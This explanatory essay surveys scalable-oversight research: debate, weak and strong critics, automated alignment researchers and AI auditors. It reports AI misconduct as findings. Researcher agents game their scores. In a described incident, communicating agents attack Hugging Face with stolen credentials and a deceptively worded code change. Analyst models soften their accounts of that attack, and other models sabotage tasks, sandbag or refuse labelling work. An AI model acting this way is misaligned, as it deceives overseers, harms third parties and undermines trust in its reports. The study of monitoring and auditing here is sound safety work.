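Weak-to-strong experiments usually use one particular model as the supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) instead compares many models as supervisors to measure how fast skill at oversight grows with general ability.

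They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and score models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each model gets one rating as overseer and another in the opposing role, both based only on its results in that game. Its general ability has a separate rating, taken from Chatbot Arena. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

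An overseer with a lead of 200 points should win 76 per cent of the time, and one with equal skill half the time.

Engels and colleagues propose that a model's rating in a game depends on its general rating in three stages. Below some minimum, extra ability makes no difference, as with a toddler who loses every game of chess even after becoming slightly cleverer. Above the minimum, the game rating rises steadily. It eventually levels off because there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Suppose the minimum is 1,000, the rise stops at 1,300, and each general point in between adds half a point in the game. A model with a general rating of 1,200 is then rated 100 points higher in the game than models at or below the minimum. Models at 1,300 and 1,500 are both rated 150 points higher.

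The slope of the middle stage measures how much general ability carries over into supervision. A slope of zero would mean that more capable models were no better at supervising.

All three stages appeared in a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, so once a model has discovered this, being smarter doesn't help it.

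The debate experiments by Engels and colleagues are closer to real supervision. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, while the debaters' rating stayed about the same. The researchers expected this because the two debaters work against each other. They found a similar pattern in reading comprehension and logic, but on a set of yes-or-no questions the judges' ratings were mostly flat too. The debates are therefore evidence for the rising part of the curve, but not for where the minimum is or when improvement stops.

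Engels and colleagues also calculated how well debate would work in a chain, where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. For example, if one big step succeeds 50 per cent of the time and each of two smaller steps succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the two-step chain succeeds about 56 per cent of the time. For a general gap of 400 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven, they estimate a success rate of 51.7 per cent with the best number of steps. That rate is too low to be useful as a safeguard, but it applies to their particular debates and not to oversight in general.

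### Weak judges with a strong critic

Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped judges most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Supplying missing evidence is different from making evidence easier to assess, so the study used tasks where the judge sees everything: 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

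A strong model writes a solution and argues for it. In one version of the experiment, a weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. In the other, a second copy of the strong model states whether it agrees and why before the judge decides. The second copy is free to agree, so neither copy has to defend a position it judges false. The judge's score is the average of its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, and a judge that accepts everything gets zero on the wrong ones.

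| Task | Strong model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
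| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The critic helped three of the five judges, mainly by making them accept fewer wrong solutions. Their false-positive rates fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected about as many right solutions as before. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen pair was only 7.3 points.

In the successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if a critic claims that a program prints 3 for a certain input when it should print 4, the judge can settle the matter by tracing the program on that input. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges did far less checking of their own once they had a critic, and summarised its disagreement as testimony. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the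 judges at spotting wrong solutions, so deferring to them couldn't have helped much.

Elasky and colleagues present their two conditions as a hypothesis. The study can't show which matters more, because both failed in the same two pairs. The successful pairs were also the most capable overall, and each judge came from the same family as its critic, so the two may share some errors.

The results suggest that a judge can need much less skill than the solver. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but gained a great deal from the critic, whereas Qwen3-4B solved half of its programming problems and gained nothing. The judge seems to need enough skill to test a specific objection, and the habit of doing so.

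The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit. Further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt, although the theory of debate relies on them to narrow a disagreement to something the judge can check. Extra rounds might matter more for arguments too long to check at once, or for training debaters to be honest, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

### Weak critics of strong models

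Jin, Li and colleagues reversed the roles in their experiments by having the weak model write the critique and the strong model decide what to do with it. They reason that a critic can help without solving the problem or finding every error, for example by suggesting that the solver check a boundary case or reread a condition.

They had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. They compared this with letting the strong model answer on its own, over one attempt and over 16:

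| Task | One attempt: alone | One attempt: with critique | At least one of 16 right: alone | At least one of 16 right: with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The critic could solve only 40 per cent of the mathematics problems itself. But the gain in mathematics on a single attempt was two problems out of 60, and the gain in science was also small. The larger gains over 16 attempts help only someone who can tell which of the 16 answers is right.

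Some of the improvement may also come from having the model revise its work, regardless of the critique's content. Jin, Li and colleagues tested deliberately bad feedback. For each question they chose, where they could, a critique that had led the strong model to abandon a right answer, and used it for all 16 attempts. In science the gain disappeared, and the model scored 83.3 per cent. But in following instructions it still scored 88.0 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent alone. The comparison was with fresh attempts, so it doesn't show how well the model would have done by rereading its answer without a critique.

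They then used the critiques to train the strong model to answer as it would have after reading a good critique, and they report that it improved over successive rounds. They kept only critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revised answer. Checking that the answer was correct requires an answer key, so the weak critic was not supervising the strong model alone. Without a key, something else would have to filter out the misleading critiques.

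In both this study and the debate study, a critique helps when the recipient can tell whether it is sound. A weak judge can do this if the critic points to something checkable. A strong solver can often do so even when the critique is vague, provided the solver is trying to get the answer right. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but a supervisor may be most concerned about models that are not trying to answer correctly.

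### Automated researchers

Anthropic has also asked AI agents to improve the methods of supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the agents' goal was to raise its PGR.

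Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Several of their methods try to identify the reliable labels. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. Another reached 0.78 by asking the untrained student the same question in several wordings, using its answers to estimate when the teacher was likely to be wrong, and correcting the labels accordingly. This second method works well if the student's opinions are sincere, but it would be a risky way to supervise a model whose opinions are in doubt.

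The comparison with people exaggerates the agents' advantage. The human researchers had far fewer working hours and tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, so some of their 0.97 score probably comes from choosing attempts that happened to do well on that test.

Testing the methods in other settings gives a better idea of their value. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 when the student judged mathematics answers and 0.47 when it judged code, about double the human result for code. The next best achieved 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish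 from chance. They suspect that they extracted the stronger model's opinions too crudely, and they tried only one idea.

The agents also tried to raise their scores in ways that had nothing to do with supervision. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the score to work out the correct label. The researchers disqualified these results, but they had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

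The agents also progressed much faster when people gave each one a different but vague starting point, such as reweighting the data, than when all nine chose freely, because undirected agents soon converged on the same few ideas. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made the agents worse, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tried an idea in a small test.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten flaws in a model's behaviour, including deceiving users, agreeing with their mistaken beliefs and revealing private information. For each flaw, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to retrain a small model. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics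 or following instructions.

Each flaw had three to five benchmarks. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement on each, so 80 per cent on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another would average 40 per cent, and a zero on any benchmark would make the whole score zero. The best methods for each flaw scored between 26 per cent (agreeing with users' mistakes) and 96 per cent (exploiting loopholes in a goal).

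Measures that the agents had not optimised improved too. For all ten flaws, the top method did better than no training when tested on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in longer conversations with an AI auditor.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the flaws, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more informative finding is that giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did.

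The monitors detected cheating less often than in the April study. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and none of the methods reported in the paper came from a flagged attempt. Most of the flagged attempts involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In one experiment, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its roughly 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an audit of the ten flaws. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent. However, the two models were close in general capability (156 against 158 on one index), and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on this audit, whereas Anthropic's training has to cover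 much more.

These studies are strong evidence that agents can search for better training methods when they have a good score to aim at. They are weaker evidence of skill at supervision, because people chose the flaws, decided how to measure them and ruled on what counted as cheating. The choice of measure mattered in one of the August tests, where agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several and their improvements did not generalise. PostTrainBench had already shown that agents can raise a narrow score without producing a generally good model.

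The results on unseen tests show more than skill at raising one number. Finding a method that also reduces deception in unfamiliar conversations is useful to a supervisor. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise. Noticing such failures is part of a supervisor's job, and neither study tested whether the agents could do it.

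### AI auditors at work

An investigation in the summer of 2026 relied on AI agents for this kind of open-ended work. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages during a test, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days to work out what the agents had done and why. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

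Nobody could read all this in six days, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing. METR found that these analysts often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

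The analysts also made more ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Checking their work was difficult because they produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting what mattered most. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

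GPT-5.6 Sol hardly lacked the technical ability, since other copies of the model had taken part in the attack and made up about 5 per cent of the agents. That connection may have made the analysts more sympathetic. METR could not rule out that they were deliberately misleading, although it noticed no instance of lying. It had no independent analyst for comparison, so it could not separate the effect of reviewing a related model from the effect of reading a long transcript written from one point of view. Better instructions helped somewhat.

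Anthropic had a similar result in a controlled test of the audit it performs before releasing a model. Of three models that had been made to sabotage their work, its automated auditor identified only one on its own. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning. The auditor was therefore useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but less reliable at recognising the sabotage in them.

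Neither account gives an error rate, but Hall and Thompson (2026) measured one in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, a pilot study published in October. They asked models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to find misbehaviour in agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. When they allowed the models false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the cases of cheating on a task and about 80 per cent of sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability.

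The practical value of those figures depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor would catch 80 of them and raise 495 false alarms among the other 9,900. A person would have to read 575 transcripts to find the 80 real cases. That is much better than reading all 10,000, but it would not uncover the 20 cases that the auditor missed.

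Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate works by subtracting the expected false alarms. In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 per cent of transcripts, and the calculation is

(5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%

For rare behaviour, though, this calculation needs a very accurate false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5.5 per cent instead of 5, the calculation would put sandbagging at 1.7 per cent, two-thirds more than there was.

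Most of the sandbagging cases were also artificial. Their creators typically told a model to sabotage a task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbags without being told to might leave different traces. Auditors also needed more than capability. Hall and Thompson tried to include two other strong models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts.

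### Training models to oversee

If general ability doesn't reliably produce a good overseer, developers could train models for the job. Transluce, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, is trying to train specialised models that are better than any person at testing other models and answering questions about them.

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) says an overseer should be able to tell, for example, when a model sandbags or whether it has a goal it would not admit to. Steinhardt proposes turning each such question into a short program that runs an experiment on the model. To look for sandbagging, a program could give the model the same tasks with and without a label saying they are a safety test, have another model rate the work out of ten, and report whether the unlabelled work scores more than 1.5 points higher.

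The overseer would train on a very large number of these experiments, seeing some of the results and learning to predict the rest, such as which kinds of task produce a gap. Further training would reward it for solving harder problems of this kind, and a last stage would teach it to translate people's questions into programs and explain the results. A person could then check an answer by running the program instead of trusting the overseer.

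The approach is attractive because its training data needs no human judge. Steinhardt argues that the data can never be wrong, because running a program shows what the model actually did. That is true of the program's output, but the program may not measure what its author intended. In the sandbagging example, the rating comes from an ordinary language model, with all the weaknesses of a model judge. The model being tested might also score lower on the labelled tasks because the label distracts it, so someone still has to decide whether a drop of 1.5 points is sandbagging.

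Even so, the plan addresses a real gap. A model can be excellent at programming and know little about how a particular model behaves under pressure, just as a mathematician may know little about the mistakes children make. Steinhardt's overseer would learn this from thousands of experiments on the model it has to supervise. CriticGPT is encouraging evidence that practice at a supervising task can substitute for a large increase in general ability. The overseer is still a proposal, and Steinhardt describes the idea that every well-defined question can become such a program as a hypothesis.

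Narrower specialists already exist, such as the lie detector that Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used while labelling training data in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. People who label answers sometimes prefer a deceptive one without realising it, which teaches the model to deceive. The detector picks out suspicious answers and sends them to more careful and expensive reviewers. As the models in training grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34 to 14 per cent. But the detector was unreliable on data unlike its own training data, so a developer would have to test it again for each new kind of task.
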